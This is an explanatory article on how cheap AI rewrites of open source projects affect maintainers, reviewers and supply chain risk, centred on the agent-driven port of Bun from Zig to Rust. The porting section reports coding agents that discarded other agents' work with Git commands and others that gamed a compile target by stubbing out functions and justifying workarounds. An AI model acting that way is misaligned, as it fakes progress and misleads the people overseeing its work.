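# How cheap AI rewrites of open source projects affect maintainers, reviewers and supply chain risk

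## How open source software is maintained and depended on

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on under the terms of a licence. In *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), Black Duck, a company that audits software, found open source components in 98% of the 947 commercial codebases it examined between November 2024 and October 2025. Maintainers run an open source project and have the right to accept changes to its code and publish releases. Contributors propose changes, usually without the right to accept them.

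For most of the history of open source, replacing a large project's code took months or years. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps, have cut that to days. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used them to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, and in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) he estimated that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI he used. The same year, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, replaced its code with an AI-written version. When one maintainer can replace a project's code this way, it raises the questions of who checks the new code and who bears the risk when it is wrong.

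### From a proposed change to the programs that run it

Suppose a programmer notices that a library for handling dates gets leap years wrong. She corrects her own copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can read line by line on a site such as GitHub. Automated tests run on the new version. A maintainer reads the change, perhaps asks for revisions, and merges it into the project's main code. Most users get the fix only after a maintainer bundles the merged changes into a numbered release and uploads it to a package registry, such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Programs fetch their dependencies, the packages they need to build or run, from these registries.

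Packagers at Linux distributions such as Debian take a project's source code, build it themselves and ship the result to their own users, adding patches where they see fit. Andrew Nesbitt explains in *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026) that if a project's maintainer disappears, these packagers can repair the software without waiting for the project. On a registry, by contrast, the package's name belongs to whoever registered it, and if that person has gone, nobody else can publish a repaired version under the same name.

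Most programs that run the corrected date library include it indirectly. Their developers might have picked a web framework that needs a calendar package, which in turn needs the date library. Programmers call packages acquired this way transitive dependencies, and by Black Duck's count they make up 64% of the open source components in a typical codebase. The average application in its audits had 1,180 components, up from 911 a year earlier. No team of ordinary size reads the code of 1,180 components, so in practice teams rely on each project's maintainers to have read it.

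New releases reach the projects that depend on them at very different speeds. Some projects accept a range of versions, and their build tools may pick up a new release without anyone deciding to install it. Others specify an exact version and keep it for years. Only 7% of the components in Black Duck's audits were the latest version, and 41% were ten or more versions behind. A maintainer who publishes a complete rewrite as the next release therefore reaches some users the same day, while others keep running the old code for years.

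An open source update can reach users without a second person having read it. Maintainers can often merge their own changes without review, and the files they upload to the registry need not match the public source code. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) measured both problems in updates to widely used packages. Only part of the code had been reviewed in 52.5% of the updates, and only 9.0% of the packages had full review for every update in the data. In 20.1% of the updates, at least one file could not be traced to the project's source repository. Unreviewed code was therefore reaching users well before coding agents could write whole projects. A large rewrite increases the amount that arrives at once, from part of an update to nearly the entire package.

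### What review does

Code review began as a formal, time-consuming procedure. In 1976, Michael Fagan described inspections at IBM in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Today a reviewer usually reads a change alone, in a web page or desktop tool, and comments beside the relevant lines.

The obvious purpose of code review is to catch mistakes, and it catches some, though fewer than most programmers expect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers and testers, surveyed 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested tidier or more readable code. Most of the comments about defects concerned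 minor logic errors, and only five of the 570 comments concerned security.

Programmers said that reviewers miss deep faults because it is hard to understand someone else's change. Of those surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as more detailed and more likely to expose subtle defects. Right after a large rewrite, nobody has years of experience with the new files, so the project lacks the reviewers who are best at finding subtle faults, except to the degree that the new code mirrors the old.

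Review also spreads knowledge. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason for doing it. Managers valued it for preparing "backup developers" in areas that only one or two experts understood, and for making sure that nobody could change the code in secret. Later research has repeated the point, and both sides of the present argument accept it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites earlier work at Microsoft that identified shared knowledge and easier maintenance as the main value of review.

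Those studies looked at colleagues at one company. In open source, the contributor and the reviewer often start as strangers, and review is how they get to know each other. Over months, a maintainer sees whether a contributor's fixes keep working and how the person responds to criticism, then can decide whether to share the right to merge and publish. Projects differ enormously in how much evidence they require. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* contrasts Debian, where newcomers must study a manual, find a mentor and meet an existing member in person, with the early npm community, where one popular blog post advised giving commit access to anyone who sent a pull request. A patient attacker can also build a good record. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026), Toomore Chiang notes that the malicious releases in the xz backdoor, a 2024 attack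 on a common compression tool, came from a developer account the project already trusted.

### Why so much rests on one or two people

Many projects have no second maintainer to review changes. Open Source Security (2025) found that about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month had a single maintainer. Across all 11.8 million projects in ecosyste.ms, a public catalogue of open source, about 7 million had one maintainer, and the catalogue had no figure for another 4 million. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found an average of 2.83 maintainers for the 5,000 most popular npm packages. The two results are compatible because a few packages with large teams raise the average.

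A package typically starts as one person's solution to their own problem, and others adopt it because it works and is free. The usual way to gain a second maintainer is slow. LeadDev's *AI-generated abandonware is hollowing out open source* (2026) describes how a user reads the documentation, runs into a problem, asks about it in public and sometimes comes back with a fix. Most users never get that far. Maintainers lose interest or change jobs, and usually nobody takes over, according to *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 28,100 widely used npm packages from 2015 to 2020 and found that 15% became abandoned. Only 18% of the projects that depended directly on an abandoned package removed it.

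The most often quoted figure on neglected code comes from Black Duck's 2026 audits, which found that 93% of codebases contained components with no development for at least two years, up from 91% the year before. Black Duck, which sells these audits, calls components that are still in use but not actively maintained "zombie components". The figure counts codebases with at least one inactive component, so it shows how widespread exposure to neglected code is, but not how much of the code is neglected. If only one component in a hundred were inactive, an application with 1,180 components would still contain about a dozen inactive ones. A lack of recent changes can also simply mean that a small package is finished.

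Nesbitt tried to avoid that last difficulty by asking whether anyone would respond to a problem. He examined 5,874 source repositories behind the most heavily used packages on sixteen package managers. He counted a repository as dead only if its owner had archived it, or if people had filed issues or pull requests in the past year and nobody with write access had reacted.

| State of the repository | Share |
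| --- | --- |
| Active: regular changes or a release in the past year | 48.8% |
| Dormant: little development, but someone with access still responds | 20.2% |
| Dead: archived, or no response to issues and pull requests | 12.1% |
| Unknown: no activity, and nobody has asked for any | 18.9% |

The figures for critical repositories are probably the better guide. About half of these repositories are clearly maintained, and one in eight is clearly not. Among the packages in the dead and dormant groups, 1,414 have exactly one account with the right to publish. An AI agent could write a replacement for any of these packages in an afternoon, but only the holder of that account could deliver it to existing users under the old name.

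### Why projects seldom rewrote everything

For 25 years, the standard advice on large software rewrites has been not to attempt them. The best-known source of this advice is *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky about Netscape, whose web browser had once led the market. Netscape threw away its code and started again. Almost three years passed between version 4.0 and the first public test of version 6.0, and the company's market share collapsed during that time.

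One of his reasons is that the company pays years of salaries to produce a program that already exists. Another is that during those years it can ship only the old version and cannot respond to what customers want, which gives competitors two or three years to get ahead.

Spolsky also argued that old code looks messy largely because of the bug fixes in it. A strange extra line may be there because the program once crashed on a computer short of memory, a bug that may have taken weeks of real use to find. Programmers who want to start over usually misjudge such lines, because "it's harder to read code than to write it". When they discard the code, they lose the fixes too, and since the team has often changed by then, the new programmers repeat many of the old mistakes.

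Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, objected that open source works differently. Its developers' discussions of changes are archived publicly, and version control can show who changed a given line and why. The original authors tend to stay around, so later developers can ask them about strange code. The old version remains available, and someone else can maintain it if the new one disappoints. Landley pointed to the Linux kernel, whose developers had replaced major parts such as the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. They ran the old and new versions side by side, and the people who had written the old code reviewed its replacement.

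Coding agents remove most of the objection that rewrites take too long. Sumner wrote that "historically, rewrites are a terrible idea" because they meant a year of work without bug fixes, security fixes or new features, but the rewrite with agents took eleven days. The objection that rewrites lose the knowledge built into old code is harder to answer. An agent can run the new code against the project's tests and restore any old fixes they cover, but a fix that no test covers can disappear without anyone noticing. Landley's safeguards also weaken when the work goes this fast. The old history still exists after a rewrite, but a programmer who looks up a line in a new file will find the date of the rewrite, not the crash that first made the line necessary. The people who wrote the old code can hardly give a million new lines the kind of review that the kernel developers gave a scheduler.

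### Ports, fresh implementations and outsiders' copies

How much knowledge survives depends on the kind of rewrite. A port moves a program to another language while keeping its structure and behaviour. Sumner had agents translate Bun file by file and checked the result with the project's existing test suite. The translation keeps many old fixes even where no test covers them, and a maintainer who knew the old files can find the matching code in the new ones.

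In a fresh implementation, the developer aims for the same outward behaviour with a new internal design, in the same language or a different one. The chardet rewrite is a fresh implementation, according to its maintainer. This approach can produce smaller and faster code than a port, but an undocumented fix survives only if a test happens to require it. Whether the new code derives from the old also matters legally, because some open source licences are copyleft, meaning that anyone who distributes a modified version must share it under the same terms.

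An outsider can make either kind without any rights in the project, by pointing an agent at its public code or tests and publishing the result elsewhere. In February 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, suggested hiding their tests to prevent this, though one of them later said it was mostly a joke. Bleasel (2026) recounts this in *The value of open source* and says the programmer Malte Ubl named such copies "slop forks". Bleasel is not very worried about them, because open source licences always allowed copying and a copy was never expensive.

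For the people downstream, the important difference is how the new code reaches them. They have to go and choose an outsider's copy. A maintainer's rewrite can arrive under the name they already trust, as an ordinary update, and many of them will not know that anything unusual has happened. Opinions on whether that is acceptable, and on what should replace the old safeguards, fall into five broad views:

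- A rewrite that passes a thorough test suite makes a project safer, especially if the new language rules out whole classes of error.
- Code that no person has read passes the risk of undiscovered faults from the maintainer, who saves the time, to users who had no say.
- Review exists above all to train contributors, so a project that leaves writing and checking to agents stops producing its next maintainers.
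- A project whose code someone has replaced wholesale is a new project and needs a new name, so that the old name and licence stay with the old code.
- Now that code is cheap, users should have agents generate their own copies of what they need and depend less on shared packages.

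## The view that a tested rewrite makes a project safer

The most detailed argument for this view is Sumner's July 2026 account of porting Bun. He argues that many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes that Zig allows and Rust's compiler rejects, and that a large enough test suite can show whether the translated program still behaves like the old one. If both claims hold, users get the same program with fewer ways to crash. Sumner has a stake in the answer because he works for Anthropic, and he did much of the port with a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

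Bun is a demanding case. It is a runtime, a program that executes JavaScript outside a web browser, and it also installs packages, runs tests and bundles a program's files for delivery. Its team counts over 22 million downloads a month. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, so a fault in Bun can affect people who have never heard of it.

### The memory faults behind the port

A running program reserves memory and has to release it after use. If it fails to do so, its memory use slowly grows, which is called a leak. Using memory after releasing it is a fault called a use-after-free.

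Bun 1.3.14, the last version in Zig, fixed one of these in its compression code. A JavaScript program could start compressing data on a background thread and then reset the compressor before the thread finished. The thread would keep using memory that Bun had already released. That memory might by then hold something unrelated, so the thread could crash the program or corrupt other data. Attackers can sometimes use such a fault to run their own code. Sumner listed a sample of 13 faults that the team fixed in that release, including four use-after-frees and five leaks.

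Bun is especially prone to these bugs because it mixes two ways of managing memory. JavaScript's garbage collector releases unused memory automatically, while Zig programmers have to release it themselves. When code passes values between the two, programmers have to keep track of which system owns each value. Sumner does not blame Zig, and notes that other Zig projects do not have the bugs Bun had.

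The team already used tools that check for memory errors during tests, and fed Bun's functions random input around the clock to provoke crashes. Both methods find a fault only when a run triggers it. Sumner wanted to find faults before the code ran.

### What Rust's compiler can rule out

In Zig, a programmer who reserves memory usually adds a line beginning with `defer` to release it at the end of the block. Every place that uses the memory needs its own line, and programmers forget to add it, especially in rarely used error-handling code. In Rust, the programmer describes the cleanup once for each type of value, and the compiler inserts it wherever a value of that type goes out of scope.

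Rust also gives every value a single owner. Other code may borrow a reference to the value, but the compiler rejects the program if that reference could outlive the value. This rule turns most use-after-free bugs into compiler errors. Rust still permits leaks, though automatic cleanup makes them rarer.

The team could have imposed similar rules in Zig, and had started to by adding pointer types modelled on Rust's. Tero Piirainen, a developer who builds his own software on Bun, argued in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the AI effort should have gone into disciplined Zig that people understand. He wrote that he never saw Sumner seriously consider this. Sumner did consider it in his July account, but rejected the Zig pointer types because they were awkward to use and depended on reviewers to notice when someone had not used them.

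Piirainen still has a point about the evidence. Nobody tried having 64 agents spend 11 days looking for memory faults in the Zig code, so some of the improvement in Bun may come from the amount of attention the code received.

### Preparing the translation

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner decided to translate all of it into Rust at once, because replacing it piece by piece would have required temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. He also kept the translation as literal as possible and put off tidying the Rust until after the release.

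He began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the answers as a porting guide.

A second document dealt with lifetimes. Rust's compiler requires information about how long each piece of memory stays valid and which part of the program owns it, which Zig code does not have to state. Sumner had agents trace how Bun used every field of every data structure and propose a lifetime for each. Two more agents criticised each proposal. The results went into a table that later agents consulted as they translated. This step probably did more than any other to preserve what the old code contained, because it recorded facts that the Zig programmers had known but not written down.

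Sumner then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448, but the full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents each, so about 64 agents ran at once. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

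### One agent writes, two object and one repairs

In each group of four agents, one wrote the Rust code, two looked for faults in it, and the fourth applied the corrections. Sumner separated the roles because, in his experience, an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, much as a human author is. The reviewing agents therefore saw the code without the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the change was wrong.

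A reviewing agent caught one fault that the compiler missed, because the compiler cannot check what a C library does with memory it receives. Bun uses a C library called libuv to close the channels through which it talks to other programs, and libuv does not finish closing a channel immediately. The translated code handed the channel's memory to libuv and then reached the end of a block, where Rust automatically released that memory. Libuv would have kept using the memory and then released it a second time. Rust's automatic cleanup prevents most faults of this kind, but it caused this one. The correction left the release to the code that runs when libuv has finished.

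Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it and had the agents redo the work. He also read a lot of the new Rust side by side with the Zig, but for most of the million lines he relied on checking that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

### From 16,000 errors to a passing test suite

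Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. Sumner wanted to divide the new version into about 100 crates, Rust's separately compiled units, so that it would build faster. Two crates cannot depend on each other, and Bun's code had many circular dependencies. After agents moved the affected code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner saved them to files, sorted by crate, and had the groups of four work on them.

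Some agents that were told to make the crates compile replaced troublesome functions with stubs, which have the right name but do none of the work. Others wrote long comments explaining why a workaround was acceptable. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He had noticed it because he was reading the output, whereas a count of compiler errors would have shown only good progress.

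The first version that compiled crashed as soon as it started. Agents repaired it one command at a time until it could run Bun's tests, and then turned to the tests themselves.

The port depended on the Bun team's decision, years earlier, to write its tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. The tests run as ordinary programs on top of Bun, so they work the same whatever language Bun is written in. Tests that check only a program's outward behaviour are called a conformance test suite. Bun's suite is unusually demanding. Some tests use up every network connection the machine allows or start about 10,000 processes, and the computer running the agents ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

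When the new version first ran on the project's own build machines, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. The full test suite passed first on Linux and last on Windows. Sumner checked that the tests were running and that no agent had set any to be skipped. On May 14 he merged the port, which added 1,009,272 lines.

| Platform | Checks performed | Tests | Test files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
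| Debian 13 (Linux) | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

The number of tests is a better guide to how much of Bun's behaviour the suite covers than the number of checks, which people usually quote, because a check inside a loop counts every time the loop runs. Few open source projects have a comparable number of either. A maintainer whose project has 200 tests could follow Sumner's method exactly and learn much less from a passing result.

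At Anthropic's list prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000. For a company, that was cheap compared with a year's work by three engineers. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that people who work at Anthropic do not have to pay for their tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. A volunteer maintaining a package alone would have to pay for them.

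### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The clearest example involves an assertion, a line that checks something the programmer believes must be true and stops the program if it is false. Bun has a development server that updates a web page in the browser whenever the programmer edits a file. To do this it keeps a list of files and the connections between them. One line of the Zig code added a file to this list and, at the same time, checked that the file had landed in the expected position. In simplified form, the old and new lines looked like this:

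```
// Zig
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it. Here, evaluating the argument adds the file to the list in every build.

Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, an instruction that the compiler expands into other code. In debug builds, which programmers use while developing, it expands into a check much like Zig's. In the release builds that users receive, it expands into nothing. The compiler drops the whole line, including the part that added the file. Users of some React projects found that their pages stopped updating and showed an error, while a developer who tried the same thing in a debug build saw it work. A correct translation keeps the two steps apart:

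```
let position = graph.insert_stale(file);
debug_assert!(position == expected);
```

A reviewer comparing the Zig with the faulty Rust sees two nearly identical lines. The port's literal style helped the team follow the code, but it also made this type of mistake easy to overlook.

A different regression came from unfinished work. Bun keeps a list of long file names and extends it in blocks as it fills up. Each block had room for 2,048 names in the Zig code, but an agent working on the port set the size to 64 as a placeholder. It left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but this was never done. The limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached it. Those projects then hit an old bug, copied from the Zig code, that could make Bun write just past the end of a list.

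Rust stopped the program at that point, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have overwritten whatever came next. This counts in favour of the port, but Sumner himself notes that Zig can perform the same check. The team had switched it off on those two systems and kept it only on Windows. Part of the new safety was therefore available in Zig, with some loss of speed.

### Evidence that the new version works better

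Sumner weighs the 19 regressions against 128 bugs that he could reproduce in version 1.3.14 and that the Rust version fixes. They range from memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. The largest improvement he measured was in bundling. The Zig version leaked about 3 MB of memory with each bundling job and was using 6,745 MB after 2,000 jobs in one process. The Rust version levelled off at 609 MB.

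The totals of 128 old bugs fixed and 19 new ones found are not directly comparable, because the team searched for old bugs, using better leak-finding tools than it had before, while new ones were found only when somebody ran into them. In July, the public could get the Rust version only as a canary build, an early version for willing testers. Still, the bundling leak supports Sumner's claim about the language. The team had not merged an earlier attempt to fix it in Zig, partly because it was hard to be confident that the fix was right without automatic cleanup.

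Prisma, a company that makes database tools, provided evidence from outside the team. Its hosting service, Prisma Compute, runs customers' programs on Bun. The service pauses a program when nobody is using it and wakes it when traffic returns, so a program may run for months with many interruptions. Prisma had found two serious problems with the Zig version of Bun under these conditions.

One was a memory leak. A short script repeatedly read the same stored file in a container with 1 GiB of memory and triggered Bun's garbage collector after each read. Memory use should have stayed level. With the stable Zig version, it passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads and kept growing until the system killed the container. With the Rust canary, it never went above roughly 118 MiB in 4,096 reads. Both builds had the version number 1.3.14, so this is about as clean a comparison of the two as anyone has published.

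The other problem concerned database connections. Bun keeps a pool of open connections to avoid making a new one for every query. After a pause those connections were dead, but the Zig version still treated them as live, and new queries waited forever without any error. The pool recovered in the Rust version. This result is harder to credit to Rust, because nothing in the language prevents this kind of bug and a faithful port would normally copy it. Rust's automatic cleanup may have fixed it indirectly, or another change in the same build may have.

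Prisma said that the pool failure it kept hitting had gone away, but did not claim that every pool failure had. The company launched its public beta on Bun's canary version because the alternatives were a stable version with known faults or a private copy of Bun that it would have to keep patching indefinitely. The service left beta in August 2026. Prisma's engineers also found the Rust code easier to contribute to than the Zig code.

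### The code that Rust does not check

Rust's guarantees apply to safe code. A programmer can also mark a block as `unsafe`, which allows operations the compiler cannot verify, such as following a raw memory address that came from a C library. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in such blocks, a share Sumner gives as about 4%. Of these blocks, 78% are a single line, typically a call into a C library or an address that came from C++ code.

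Piirainen took the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the port had not delivered the memory safety that justified it. He is partly right, because an error in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code relies on, so memory faults can still affect the other 96% of the code. But the compiler checked none of the Zig version for these errors. Someone looking for memory faults in Bun can now start with 27,000 marked lines, whereas the Zig version had over half a million lines and nothing to mark the risky ones.

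The marked lines did contain faults, and developers began to find them almost at once. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026), a digest of changes to Bun during the week of the merge, describes a new routine check with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports memory errors the compiler cannot detect. While adding the check, Bun's developers fixed a serious error in one of the program's basic data structures. The code had compiled even though it gave two parts of the program exclusive access to the same memory.

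By July the team had also completed 11 rounds of automated security review with Claude and had begun feeding random input to every parser in Bun. A parser turns text, such as a program or a settings file, into a form Bun can use, and attackers often start there. After 100 billion runs, the random testing had led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

Sumner expects the share of unsafe code to fall as the team rewrites the literal translation into more natural Rust. The share cannot reach zero because about a fifth of Bun's code was C++ before the port, and Bun also contains large C and C++ libraries made by other groups, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

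### Bun's record since the merge

Anthropic has shipped the Rust version in Claude Code since June 17, long before it was stable. Sumner reported that the program started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, independently confirmed the switch by searching the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. He found the names of 563 Rust source files and the number of a Bun version that was not yet released. He estimated that the port was running on millions of devices. That is a serious test, but only of the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

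The public release came later than the team had promised. Piirainen collected the team's announcements, which first promised version 1.4 for July 7, then for "Monday" and "tomorrow". Sumner and colleagues announced the stable version on August 20 in *Bun 1.4* (2026). The agents had translated Bun in 11 days, and turning the result into a release took another 98. Users of stable Bun went 100 days without a new version, which Piirainen called the longest gap since 2022. That was still far less than the year Sumner expected a traditional rewrite to take. The team also added many new features in those months, so the port does not account for the whole delay.

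The work of maintaining Bun also changed. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code) by an automated account called robobun in the month before the release, and 790 by Sumner. More than 5,000 pull requests were open, and Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of them now "come from Claude prompting Claude".

According to the release post, Bun 1.4 fixes over 2,900 issues, uses much less memory, and passes 1,517 more of the tests written for Node.js, the older runtime that Bun aims to replace. These figures cover all the team's work since version 1.3.0, including months of work in Zig, so they are weaker evidence for Rust than they seem. Some of the memory savings came from changing the component that allocates memory, which the team could have done in either language.

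Fixes have continued at a steady rate. On September 4, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) reported 202 fixed issues, and on October 10, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported another 166. These totals include old bugs and requests as well as new faults, so they do not measure how many problems the port caused.

One fault from the September list shows a limit of the argument from memory safety, because it was not a memory error and the compiler did not detect it. When Bun connected to a secure website, it was supposed to check that the server's certificate matched the address the program had requested. If the program set its own Host header, the line in a request that names the intended site, Bun checked the certificate against that name instead. Many proxies, which are programs that pass requests on for others, copy this header from users' requests, so a stranger could influence which server Bun would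 trust.

*The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes how Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other developers, moved to the new version, Bun 1.4.4. Each container then used 41% less memory and started 18% faster. But the old containers also ran Node.js alongside Bun, and the new ones do not, so part of the saving must come from removing the second runtime.

Allam also warned that Bun 1.4 has an unresolved regression in how it makes HTTP/2 connections, which breaks some of Google's cloud software. He advised customers who depend on that software to stay on Bun 1.3 for now, but Trigger.dev will refuse new deployments on that version from January 5, 2027.

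Smaller users also had to make repairs. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a migration log on a Japanese engineering blog, records four things that broke when its author moved two programs from version 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. Three produced error messages or code that would no longer run. The fourth was harder to spot because a function that used to return all the waiting data now returned one piece at a time, so a program that called it once received only part of its input. All four could be fixed with simple changes to the calling code, and the blog notes that Bun's release notes list the incompatible changes. The author had few automated tests and found the problems by starting the programs and sending them requests. Bun's own tests, however many there are, cover the behaviour that its team wanted to keep, and users may have been relying on other behaviour.

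The most serious fault since the release was in code that the agents had never touched. Brotli is a compression format that Google developed for the web, and Google's C code for decompressing it contained an error that let specially made data write past the end of a block of memory. Bun moved to Rust to avoid this kind of error. According to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026), Node.js and Google released fixes on October 21. Every version of Bun up to 1.4.3 was vulnerable when it fetched compressed data from a hostile server, and version 1.4.4 fixed the flaw. Researchers at the security company Imperva used the flaw to run their own code on one build of Node.js. Nobody had shown the same on Bun, and by October 24 there were no reports of real attacks. Each program carries its own copy of Google's code and had to be updated separately,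 so Bun's users needed a fix just as Node.js users did, despite the Rust port.

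## The view that unread code passes risk to users

Most of the evidence that Bun's port works appeared after the merge. In May 2026, when other projects had to decide whether to keep supporting Bun, they knew that the new code passed Bun's tests and that no person had read most of it.

Critics consider it unfair that Sumner saves a year of engineering work while people downstream have to decide whether to trust a program that nobody fully knows, usually without the time or skill to check it. If the tests missed something, those people's programs break. Bun's case was less one-sided because Anthropic put the port into Claude Code two months before the stable release, which exposed its own customers to the risk first. A volunteer who rewrites a small library may have no such stake in the result.

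Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, gives a reason for people to read code even when it passes its tests. He maintains Apache DataFusion, an engine for running database queries, and still sees a lot of AI-generated code that works but solves the wrong problem, or hides a symptom without fixing the cause. A port is less likely to solve the wrong problem, because the original program shows what the new code should do. Lamb also knows of no valuable system in production that agents built and maintain without people reviewing much of the work. Bun comes close to being one, but people designed the original and Sumner supervised the translation.

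### Two projects that stopped following Bun

yt-dlp is a popular program for downloading videos. For YouTube it has to run some of the site's own JavaScript, and a component called ejs hands that code to a runtime such as Bun or Node.js. In yt-dlp's *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026), the project announced that it would support only Bun versions 1.2.11 through 1.3.14. Vanek, in *yt-dlp's maintainer says Bun is now 'fully vibe-coded'. Support is officially deprecated*, dates the announcement to May 20, six days after the merge, and names its writer as bashonly, one of the maintainers.

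The two ends of that range have different reasons. The lower limit excludes versions of Bun before 1.2.0 because they ignored the lockfile when building ejs. A lockfile lists the exact version of every dependency, so that each build fetches the same code. Without it, a build can pick up a newer release, including one that an attacker has just published under a trusted name, and bashonly pointed to the recent attacks of this kind on npm. Ignoring the lockfile was a known fault in Bun's Zig code and had nothing to do with AI. The limit is slightly higher than 1.2.0 so that ejs's own tests would run.

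Version 1.3.14 is the upper limit because it was the last one written in Zig. Here bashonly objected that Bun's development seemed to have turned "towards being fully vibe-coded", which means that programmers accept what an AI writes without reading it. The maintainers expected "a future headache that we'd prefer to avoid". For this limit, bashonly cited no bug, and there was no stable Rust version at the time.

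"Fully vibe-coded" is unfair to Sumner, who read much of the code and spent days correcting the process that produced it. But yt-dlp's decision to give up new versions of Bun makes sense even if the port was likely to succeed. yt-dlp lists four other JavaScript engines that can do the same job, so it loses very little, and it uses too small a part of Bun to gain much from the improvements. *Porting Ytdlp to Bun (Ytdlb)*, by a Bun user, calls the decision irrational and silly and reports no regressions in the new version.

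Anyone who avoids Bun's new code by keeping an old version for yt-dlp also keeps the old version's known faults. Version 1.3.14 lacks every later fix, including the one for October's Brotli flaw. In May, the yt-dlp project said it would support the permitted versions only while that stayed manageable, and it still had its upper limit on Bun versions in August.

Electrobun, a framework for building desktop applications, depended on Bun far more heavily, because Bun ran the main part of each application. A day after the release of Bun 1.4, Electrobun's developer announced a replacement runtime called Cottontail in Blackboard's *Cottontail, Electrobun 2.0, and Why I Decided to Jian-Yang Anthropic*. Developers who use Electrobun can still choose Bun.

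He wrote that the port had reset Bun's "battle-tested" clock to zero. Years of use had shown people where the Zig version failed, and much of that experience might not carry over to the Rust version. He also had no supported Zig version to fall back on. Bun had no long-term support edition in Zig, which would have received security and bug fixes for years but no new features. Its team was fixing bugs and memory leaks only in the Rust code, so "depending on Bun meant following Bun wherever it went". A few months earlier he had tried keeping his own modified copy of Bun. The changes worked, but he did not want to maintain them while agents rewrote the underlying code.

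Electrobun's developer had other reasons for replacing Bun. It had grown past 100 MB on Windows and included database clients that most desktop applications never use. He says the port mostly clarified a problem he was already trying to solve. He does not object to AI-written code, since he built Cottontail mainly with an OpenAI model and checked it against the tests of Node.js and Bun. Electrobun's users have therefore exchanged one young, largely AI-written runtime for another. They get some benefit from having their framework's developer control when the runtime changes, but his control does not mean that anyone has read the code.

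### Naur's argument that a program lives in its programmers

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, gives the best-developed reason to worry about code that nobody understands. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way, and can see how best to fit in a new demand.

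His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and had the annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original team. It still proposed several major changes that would have wrecked the design, although the documentation discussed at length the features it should have used. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over without their help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had been made that it was no longer useful.

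Naur considers a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes visible only when somebody needs to change the program and nobody can do so intelligently. If he is right, Bun's test suite cannot show whether the program is alive, because a dead program can pass every test. The danger to users would come later, when a fault appears and someone makes the repair in the wrong place.

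In his July account, Sumner answers the same worry without mentioning Naur: "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code." To support this, he prints one function in both languages, and the structure, comments and most of the names match. This is a strong reply on Naur's own terms, because the theory of Bun was in its programmers, who stayed. Sumner's three hours of explaining Zig patterns to Claude also resemble the advice that made the second compiler possible.

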